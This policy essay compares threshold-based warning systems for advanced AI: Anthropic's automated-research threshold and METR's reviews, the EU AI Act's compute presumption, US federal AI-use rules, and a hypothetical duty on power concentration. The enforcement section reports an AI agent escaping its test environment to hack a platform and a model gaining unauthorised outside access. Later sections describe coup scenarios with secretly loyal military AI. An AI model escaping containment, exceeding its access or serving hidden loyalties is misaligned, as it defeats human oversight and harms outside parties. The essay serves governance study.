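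Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold and the report is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version couldn't judge its conclusions. The reviewer then receives an almost complete copy, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The trust can request a review at other times and must approve the choice of reviewer. But if Anthropic wrongly concludes that no model has crossed the threshold, it avoids the compulsory review that might have caught the mistake.

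### Defining a doubling

The automated-research threshold is the part of the policy most relevant to concentration of power. It covers AI that could dramatically speed up research in fields where fast progress might cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Anthropic currently tests for this ability only in AI research, because it is easier to assess there and could speed up research in the other fields.

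Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. For this second test, it must also be plausible that AI is responsible for much of the increase, in a way that makes further acceleration likely.

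Doubling the rate of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power used for training triples and software efficiency also triples, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, which the company must achieve in one year to double its speed. If computing power still only triples, software must become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of software progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

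Researchers would have to speed up even more, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' work and experimental computing power matter equally. Software progress then increases with the square root of their work, so tripling progress takes nine times as much work. Staff can therefore feel several times faster while the company is still below the threshold.

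Anthropic has adjusted the definition twice since February. In April it clarified that it meant the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it excluded cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, so that overall progress stays level. It reasoned that such a trend might continue without accelerating, and admitted that the threshold had proved hard to define. Both changes are sensible, but the July one also made the threshold harder to cross, one week before the cut-off date for the next risk report.

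### Below two in public, possibly above it in private

Anthropic published that report on 14 August, covering its models as of 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It still rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic was less confident in that rating than before, because models had started to score too well on its best tests for the results to be very informative.

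METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

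The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. But nobody can measure research speed to within 0.03, so for practical purposes the indicator was at the threshold. A duty to explain should handle such a close case better than an automatic trigger, because the company can admit that it doesn't know which side of the threshold it is on. Anthropic did admit this, but most plainly in the version the public couldn't read.

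METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. The public got this second opinion twelve weeks after the report, and a company that is accelerating can change a great deal in that time.

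METR had also reviewed the first risk report, from February, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version in response. Expert readers with access to the private text could therefore get the company to improve its reasoning.

### What METR measured and what readers could see

On the same day, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Between August and October its staff examined performance data on unreleased models, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They compared progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025:

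| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | About 1.9 times (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark scores with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment of most of the team, using all the evidence | About twice |

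METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. The benchmark tasks have clear answers, so the figures may overstate progress on the more open-ended parts of research.

The overall judgment rests partly on evidence that readers can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

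The company's reason is serious, because details of how to speed up AI research could help competitors do the same, and the threshold is meant to warn about faster research everywhere. But that reason would justify hiding almost any good evidence on this threshold, whether the alarm was true or false. National authorities could cite the Basel Committee's warning about the credit gap in the same way. The secrets also become more valuable as AI speeds up research, so readers may see the least evidence when they most need to check it.

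METR's terms limited the damage somewhat, because METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on them. For an October review of another part of the August report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In both cases, the company under review still set the limits on what the reviewer could publish.

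### The determination of 10 November

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argued in a personal capacity that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, an amended prospectus stated that Anthropic had determined it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the technical report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single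 model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Counting expected progress is useful in a warning system because it lets the company give warning before the full acceleration arrives. But compulsory outside review depends on whether the report covers a *model* that crosses the threshold. If the determination rests on models that don't exist yet, Anthropic could argue that its next report covers no such model and so doesn't require outside review. According to the policy, the threshold is intended to match its definition of a highly capable model, so this reading would be strained, but the wording doesn't exclude it.

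METR may have forced Anthropic to act, as the timing suggests, but Anthropic had already warned investors before METR published, and its own data pointed to the same conclusion. The choice of document may matter as much, because a company is legally liable for misleading statements in a share prospectus and so has a stronger reason to be frank there than in a voluntary safety report.

The determination also gives some support to Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Version 2.2 required, at minimum, protection against theft by states once AI dramatically accelerated progress. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans research projects aimed at unprecedented security, which suggests that it did not yet have that protection. Under the old rules, a comparable finding would probably have meant a pause or an appeal to the escape clause, so the company would have had a strong reason to keep its estimate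 just below two. Acknowledging that the threshold had been met was easier under the new rules because it had few consequences.

### The delay of 30 November

Twenty days later, chief executive Dario Amodei announced several precautions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while continuing smaller-scale research. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

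Amodei said that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. He did not say that the threshold required it, and the determination alone did not require a delay. The policy says that Anthropic may pause in circumstances its commitments don't cover, so the delay was consistent with the policy.

Supporters can fairly say that Anthropic did more than it had promised. The delay might also have been politically harder to announce if Anthropic had not first told the public how fast its research was moving. But the delay probably had little direct effect on the pace of AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

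A voluntary delay also does little to make the next warning credible. Outsiders could not have predicted the delay from the policy, and they can't hold Anthropic to a similar one next time. If the company resumes training in January with its security unchanged, it would not break any rule in the policy, although it would be expected to explain its decision.

### Lost commitments and new information

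The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, gave the rewritten policy a mixed assessment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was among those who criticised Anthropic for abandoning commitments that people had relied on. Employees, investors and policymakers may have trusted the company partly because it had promised to stop under certain conditions, but it withdrew the promise as those conditions came closer. Karnofsky replied that a company has to be able to revise a policy that isn't working.

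Karnofsky's point is reasonable in a field where nobody knew in 2023 what to measure, but it doesn't settle who should decide that a policy isn't working. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish each new version and record what changed, so outsiders can see when it weakens a commitment but can't stop it. Lohmann's model of central banking suggests an intermediate design, in which a company could override its own rule only by accepting a loss it had fixed in advance, but Version 3.4 attaches no such loss to a revision.

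However, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be sceptical about the value of risk reports, because the August report contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. He said this held only if the company was not silently leaving out the worst of it.

In the report, Anthropic disclosed that it had an internal model it didn't plan to release, and that it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from very low to low. It also disclosed that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had not covered some use by contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The old policy was in force for most of that time. Its firm commitment had led Anthropic to build the filters but had not ensured that they covered all use, and the public learned of the failure through a report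 that the old policy did not require.

The duty to publish reasons thus revealed a weakness that the promise to act had not. Anthropic could have kept the pause as the default and added regular risk reports, with outside reviewers judging whether an exception was justified. The company's argument about competitors is a stronger reason to allow exceptions than to let its own executives decide on them.

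Mowshowitz also expects AI companies to modify thresholds when crossing them seems harmless. That may sometimes be right, because an early threshold can be a false alarm. But each change can look harmless to people inside the company, who are used to the models and benefit from continuing. Outsiders would need to see the evidence to tell a false alarm from a real warning. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz accepted the November redactions as a condition of getting METR's study at all, but suggested that Congress should demand the full version. Legislators could read it in confidence, which would address the concern about helping competitors, and unlike METR, they could pass a law in response.

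The current policy also addresses the danger that a few people could use AI to gain power. At the automated-research threshold, it recommends that developers stop even their most privileged insiders, including the chief executive, from getting around the rules on how the company may use its models. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff. But the restriction on insiders is an industry recommendation, which Anthropic doesn't promise to meet alone. Its chief executive is also one of the two people who approve the report on whether the company meets it.

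## Presumptions and required reasons in AI rules

The EU's AI Act gives developers less control over their thresholds than Anthropic has under its own policy. It sets a threshold in law, presumes that a model above it is among the world's most capable, and lets the European Commission reject a developer's case for an exemption. American federal agencies that use AI also face a presumption, but each agency judges its own reasons for departing from it.

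### From a number to a presumption

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks. A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

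Capabilities are hard to measure, especially before a model exists, so the Act adds a simpler indicator. *Article 51*, as reproduced by the European Commission, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The Commission must update this threshold when technology makes it outdated.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. In the same notification, it may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to reject the argument if the developer hasn't supported it well enough.

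In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus. The amendment postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, a separate category, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission's online text of the Act, current to 27 July 2026, shows no amendment to Article 51 or 52.

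### One model through the procedure

Suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and wants to train it on 19 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.9 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵

That is more than twice the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should make this estimate before the main training run. If the company finishes its estimate on 1 March, it has until 15 March to report the figure and its method, even if training does not start until May.

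The company has a case for an exemption if it can forecast that the model will score far below the leading ones on standard tests. It must supply evidence that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. The company can't get an exemption by arguing that filters will block dangerous requests, however good the filters are, because the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for one. The company would still have a duty to reduce risk, and could count the filters towards it.

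Before rejecting an argument, the Commission must show the company a draft decision and hear its reply. The extra duties apply in the meantime, so the company gains nothing by prolonging the dispute. Under the American coup law, by contrast, aid continues until officials make a finding. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. A company that never notifies the Commission risks a fine.

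The threshold is fixed, but the standard it represents rises as the best models improve. A model trained with 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations will fall further behind them, so more of the models flagged at this level will not meet the standard. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, more developers will have good grounds for an exemption, and the Commission will have more arguments to assess.

The threshold can also miss a capable model. A developer that plans to use 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations does not have to notify the European Commission, even if better training methods make its model as capable as larger ones. The Commission can add such a model to the class on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, for which it has recruited 60 independent experts. The developer must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons in its request.

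The Commission has to publish a list of the models in the class, but Article 52 doesn't require it to publish developers' arguments or its replies. If an argument succeeded, outsiders might notice only that a model was missing from the list, and they couldn't judge whether the Commission had been too lenient.

### Following the code or showing another way

Developers can also choose how to show that they are meeting their duties. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. If a developer signs the code, the Commission focuses on checking whether the developer follows it. Under *Article 55, EU AI Act*, a developer of a systemic-risk model that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the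 Commission assesses.

The Commission's non-binding guidelines expect a developer that departs from the code of practice to explain how its measures satisfy the law. One way is a gap analysis, which compares its measures with those in the code. For example, if the code called for outside testers and the developer used only its own staff, it would have to identify this difference and show that its tests were still adequate. The developer must still meet the legal duty behind the code, whereas a British company that departs from the governance code answers to its shareholders.

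Explaining is also likely to be more work than signing. According to the guidelines, developers outside the code may receive more requests for information and model access, because the Commission will know less about their methods. Following the code may also reduce a fine. These advantages give developers a reason to sign even if their own method is better, much as British companies comply with governance provisions to avoid suspicion.

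Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories to the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. That first list included no Chinese companies. In September 2026 the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Anthropic. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the rest of the code "overreach", according to TechInformed. xAI therefore has to show by other means how it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of the code, arguing that it restricted innovation.

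Explanations from companies that do not adhere to the code could be among the most informative documents produced under the Act, because they would show where a developer's practice differs from the standard. But confidentiality rules cover what developers submit under Article 55, so the public may never see them.

### The first months of enforcement

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

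*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds procedures for using these powers. Evaluators may ask for all the access that a developer's employees have, including access to a model's weights (the parameter values produced by training). A developer has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before the European Commission can fine it. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on initial evidence of a breach.

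As with economic imbalances, the European Commission prefers to begin with dialogue. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough.

This time the Commission started using some formal powers within weeks. Its AI Office, which supervises developers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, thinks the office now expects them to have either signed the code or complied with its three chapters another way. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but it left out some developers because it had recently been in close dialogue with them,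 according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The AI Office could use its legal powers to insist on fuller explanations, whereas British shareholders have rarely insisted on them.

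Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But in its guidelines, the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run and expects developers to manage its risks from then on. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle this. If the Act doesn't cover models before they go on the market, a company could avoid these duties for a powerful model by keeping it in the laboratory, where outsiders know least about it.

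The Commission also needs enough staff to judge technical arguments. The AI Office has more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

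### When a government agency is the user

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, set rules for their use of AI. Its memorandum M-25-21 defines a use as "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to a job. OMB presumes that certain uses, including screening job applicants, meet this test.

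An agency with a high-impact use has three options:

- adopt minimum practices, such as testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and a way for people to appeal
- obtain a waiver of one or more practices from its own chief AI officer
- stop using the system

The agency can also rebut the presumption. An official must then tell the chief AI officer in writing why the use doesn't fit the definition.

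One ground for waiving a practice is that it would seriously obstruct a critical agency operation. Agencies must report waivers to OMB and disclose them, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. They must also publish justifications for waivers and for their decisions about risk, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reports that the Trump administration kept the Biden-era waiver process.

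The memorandum was still in force in August 2026, when Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office, based new hiring guidance on it. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) advises that AI can summarise and screen résumés without being high-impact if an official independently reviews the whole application and reaches their own conclusion. Merely approving the AI's output doesn't meet this condition.

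But a proper review removes much of the reason for using AI. Suppose an official has 400 applications and needs ten minutes to read each one, or about 67 hours in total. Reading only the AI's summaries might take a minute each, or under seven hours, but that wouldn't be a full independent review. An agency under pressure to hire faster has a reason to claim the review took place, and its own staff decide whether the claim is good enough. The guidance also includes sample wording for justifying a waiver, which could make requests clearer but gives agencies boilerplate to copy.

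### What American agencies published

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices or stop using high-impact systems that lacked them. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on its safeguards for 90 high-impact uses and retired four others or returned them to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. The deadline seems to have changed some decisions, although these are the agencies' own accounts.

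Other agencies neither complied fully nor claimed an exception. NASA's inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review of its one high-impact use. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among those that had published no update. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by matching their photographs against a database.

Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The entry recorded that the chief AI officer had waived the independent review and informed OMB, but the passage FedScoop quoted gave no reason. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it is unclear why the tool needed a waiver.

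Agencies could avoid the safeguards more easily by reclassifying an AI use than by seeking a waiver. The Energy Department changed two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records system. Some of these changes may have been correct, since an office assistant often has little influence on decisions about people. But an agency that wants to avoid the safeguards has good reason to dispute the high-impact label, because reclassification removes all of them, while a waiver lifts only particular ones and requires the agency to concede that the use is high-impact.

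### Who must convince whom

| Situation | Who must make the case | Who judges it | If the case fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer says a model above the EU threshold is an exception | Developer | European Commission | The extra duties continue |
| Developer of a systemic-risk model doesn't follow the EU code | Developer | European Commission | The Commission can order changes, impose a fine or have the model withdrawn |
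| US agency says a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact | Agency official | The agency, with written notice to its chief AI officer | The agency must adopt the practices, get a waiver or stop |
| US agency wants to skip a minimum practice | Agency official | The agency's chief AI officer | The agency must adopt the practice or stop |

Under both sets of rules, whoever wants an exception must make the case for it. The main difference is who judges that case. The Commission doesn't sell AI models and can impose heavy penalties, whereas an American chief AI officer works for the agency that wants to use the AI system.

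The American rules do more to involve the public, at least on paper. FedScoop could compare successive versions of public inventories to find reclassified systems, then ask the agencies about them.

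## A duty to act or explain for monitoring AI-enabled concentration of power

The EU counts the calculations used to train a single model, and American agencies classify individual uses of AI. Neither approach covers a company or government that gains power by controlling many models and the computers that run them. Researchers have started working out how to measure that kind of power, but almost none of their indicators has an agreed threshold. A duty to act or explain could still work for some indicators if power builds up slowly and someone independent can reject the explanation, but it would do little against a sudden seizure of control.

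### What could be monitored

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions for an extreme case: AI enables one actor or a small group to gain power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Once the third condition holds, a duty to explain is useless because nobody can reject the explanation. A warning threshold therefore has to apply to the first condition, before anyone knows whether the other two will follow, and some of its alarms will be false. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, since there also has to be a reason the usual means of correction would fail.

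*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to track who holds power over whom. A company might have great power over universities that need its computers, and less over a government that can regulate it. For each pair, the index would record one side's resources, how it uses them, which of the other side's actions it can influence and how strongly. Kim and colleagues warn against measuring power as a single number. Avoiding one makes their index more realistic, but it also makes a threshold harder to set. The index has no data yet because Kim and colleagues want experts from companies, governments, universities and civil society to choose the indicators first.

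Forethought, a research organisation, has studied how a small group could use AI to seize power quickly. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* quotes Tom Davidson comparing such a coup with a takeover by AI itself. In both, superhuman AI seizes power, but in a coup it does so for the people who control it. A guide of the same title from the careers charity 80,000 Hours describes three ways to gain control of enough military AI for a coup. A government could train the systems to obey one official instead of the law, a developer could build in a secret loyalty, or an attacker could hack many systems at once. The natural indicator would be whose orders the systems would follow, but there are no public data on that.

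Data on hardware are much better. According to *Hyperscalers control most compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Even this figure is open to dispute, as Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control more than two-thirds. But Epoch AI estimates that Meta owns about 10% of the total, which would leave those three at most 61%.

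Other indicators have data but no suitable threshold, or the reverse:

| Possible indicator | Public data | Agreed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing power that the five largest owners hold | 71% at the end of 2025 | None |
| One developer's share of the computing power that leading developers use | Estimates with wide margins | None |
| How far downloadable models trail the best closed ones | About four months in early 2026 | None |
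| Concentration of sales in a market | Available for some markets | Yes, for judging mergers |
| Health of elections, courts and the press | Available for most countries | None specific to AI |
| Share of a developer's research that AI does | Mostly secret | Only companies' own |
| Whose orders military AI would follow | None | None |

The four-month lag reported in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) suggests that the leading companies' advantage in models is still short-lived, although people who download a model also need computers to run it.

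Regulators usually measure market concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. Four equal firms score 2,500 and a monopoly scores 10,000, as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. Official thresholds for this score help regulators decide which mergers to examine, so a developer that grows by buying chips would not trigger them.

For political power, the V-Dem project has more than 450 indicators of democracy, according to The Steady State's *Indicators Of Authoritarian Drift*. These could show that a government had weakened the courts, but they wouldn't show whether AI had helped, and the warning might come too late.

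### What experts want to happen after a crossing

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts how strongly they agreed with statements about thresholds, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
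| A company should tell an independent public body if a model crosses a capability threshold | 1.16 |
| A company should disclose any crossing publicly | 0.81 |
| Crossing a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on release | 0.00 |

The experts agreed much more about reporting a crossing than about what should follow it. They did support pausing development when a model has an ability that no safeguard could make acceptable (1.27). Respondents from private companies were less keen on telling an independent body about a crossing, averaging 0.50 compared with 1.33 for everyone else.

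The survey was about dangerous models and did not ask about companies or governments that become too powerful. Its questions also assumed there would be thresholds, which may have made thresholds seem more desirable. But the concern about conflicts of interest should apply at least as strongly to power, because a company's own growth would cross the threshold.

### A hypothetical duty

Suppose a country that is home to several leading AI developers passes the following law. All the rules and numbers are invented.

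| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Indicator | One developer's share of the computing power used by the world's ten largest AI developers |
| Measurement | An independent statistics office publishes an estimate every quarter, using records that developers must supply |
| Threshold | 40% |
| Presumed action | The developer brings no more computing power into use until its share falls below 40% |
| Who must act or explain | The developer's board |
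| Deadline | The board has 30 days to stop expanding or publish a case for continuing |
| Who may reject the case | A review panel, which has 60 days to decide. The legislature appoints it, and opposition parties choose half the members |
| While the panel decides | The developer may not sign new contracts for computing power |
| Silence or rejection | The freeze starts at once and continues during any appeal. A misleading case also leads to a fine |
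| Reuse of a reason | The board may use the same reason once in two years, and the exception ends six months after the crossing |

The board must approve its written case before it votes to continue. The case must include:

- the board's own figure for the developer's share, with evidence if it disputes the official one
- who in the company can direct its models and computing power, and who can stop them
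- how customers and rivals could respond if the company abused its position
- a forecast of its share in each of the next two quarters
- the reading at which it would stop without further argument

No developer seems to be near 40% yet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used in December 2025. OpenAI had about 28% of their combined total, Google DeepMind 26% and Anthropic 19%. These shares would be lower if they included Chinese developers, which the data don't yet cover, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

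The freeze would limit a developer's lead without shrinking the company. If its rivals tripled their computing power each year, a frozen developer with 44% of the total would fall back to 40% in about two months. It could then grow as fast as its rivals, but no faster.

The fine is necessary because the developer would otherwise lose almost nothing by offering a bad excuse. Suppose a freeze would cost it $1 billion and the panel catches 70% of bad excuses. Without a fine, offering one reduces the expected loss to $700 million. With a fine of *F*, the expected loss is 0.7 × ($1 billion + *F*), which exceeds $1 billion only if *F* is above about $430 million.

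Even if the duty worked perfectly, this indicator would miss some kinds of concentration. The five developers together probably used less than half the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used only 10% to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the leading developers grew at the same pace until they used nearly all the world's AI computing power, their shares of the leading group's total would not change. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the top two go from 20% of the world total to about 80% within five years. To detect such growth, the law would need a second indicator that measures the leading developers' share of the world total.

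### A false alarm

Epoch AI gives a wide 90% range for each developer's computing power. If Google DeepMind were at the top of its range and the other four at the bottom of theirs, its share would be 44% instead of 26%. All five estimates are unlikely to be wrong in this way at once, but a less extreme combination of errors could still produce a false alarm.

Suppose the office reports 42% for a developer whose true share is 28%. An automatic trigger would freeze the developer's computing power for about a month and then limit its growth to its rivals' pace. If the developer had planned to quadruple its computing power that year while its rivals tripled theirs, an uncorrected error would leave it with about 30% less than planned at the end of the year. Under a duty to act or explain, the board could show the panel its contracts and electricity records, and the developer would be unable to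 sign new contracts for at most 60 days. Open discretion does best in this case because nobody has to respond to the report.

The panel would have a harder job if the reading were accurate but harmless. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) distinguishes between two kinds of measures of an AI system's performance. On some, a developer with more computing power pulls ahead but its rivals eventually catch up, while on others, spending more buys a lasting advantage. A developer with 45% could argue that its lead is temporary, and the panel would have to decide which measures matter for power. That question is still open, so a six-month exception with a forecast that can be checked against later readings is safer than a permanent one.

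### A slow rise

Suppose a developer with 28% of the group's computing power quadruples it every year while the rest of the group triples theirs. The developer's share would rise to 34% after one year, 41% after two, 48% after three and 55% after four. These growth rates are based on 2025, when OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled and the world's total roughly tripled.

Under open discretion, officials would probably never act, because no single year looks very different from the one before. An automatic trigger would freeze the developer's share soon after it passed 40%. Under a duty to act or explain, the board might tell the panel that the rise was temporary and forecast a return to 38%. If the panel believed it, the share would reach about 44% before the exception ended. The board could not use that reason again for two years, and the missed forecast would count against its next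 forecast. The duty would therefore start the freeze about six months later than an automatic trigger, a modest delay that is worth accepting to avoid the damage from false alarms.

The delay would be longer with the data available today. Epoch AI published its estimates for December 2025 in September 2026. After nine months at the same growth rates, a developer with a published share of 41% would have about 46%. The hypothetical law therefore requires developers to supply records every quarter.

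A developer near the threshold could also stay under 40% without giving up any power by moving customers to a partner's cloud service, unless the law counted the computing power the partner used to run the developer's models. Microsoft and other cloud companies run some OpenAI and Anthropic models on their own computers, and Epoch AI leaves this computing power out of its main figures. Including it might add about a quarter to each developer's total, which would raise OpenAI's share from 28% to about 32%.

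### A fast seizure

In the last scenario, a few executives and officials have secretly made the military's AI systems loyal to themselves, and they take control of the government over a weekend. The developer's share of computing power stays at 28% throughout. Neither the automatic trigger nor the duty raises an alarm. Open discretion also fails unless officials notice in time and still have people or machines that will obey them.

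A better indicator wouldn't solve the timing problem. South Korea's National Assembly ended martial law in about six hours, while the hypothetical board would have 30 days just to publish its reasons. The same problem would arise if one developer's AI started improving itself so quickly that the company pulled far ahead of its competitors between two quarterly readings.

Safeguards against this have to be in place beforehand, like the capital buffer that banks now hold in normal times. *Extreme power concentration* suggests requiring several people to authorise any consequential action by military AI, and training models to follow the law instead of simply obeying their operators. Audits could check whether these safeguards still work. An auditor who finds a secret loyalty should be able to have the system switched off immediately, because there is no good explanation for one.

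### When the explainer or its judges gain power

Under the hypothetical duty, a developer has to argue for its own continued growth, and it has an incentive to give weak arguments if they will be accepted. Like the EU's AI Act, the duty addresses this by presuming that action is required and having an outside party judge the developer's case. This works as long as the government wants to restrain the company.

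This duty fails if the government shares in the power being concentrated. In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, the United States puts all its AI development under a council of officials and executives. One company gets three of the nine seats and provides the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. A panel appointed by that government would be judging the government's own project. Opposition members could refuse to approve the government's reasons, but only while the opposition still has some influence. A foreign regulator could publish a critical report but couldn't enforce a freeze.

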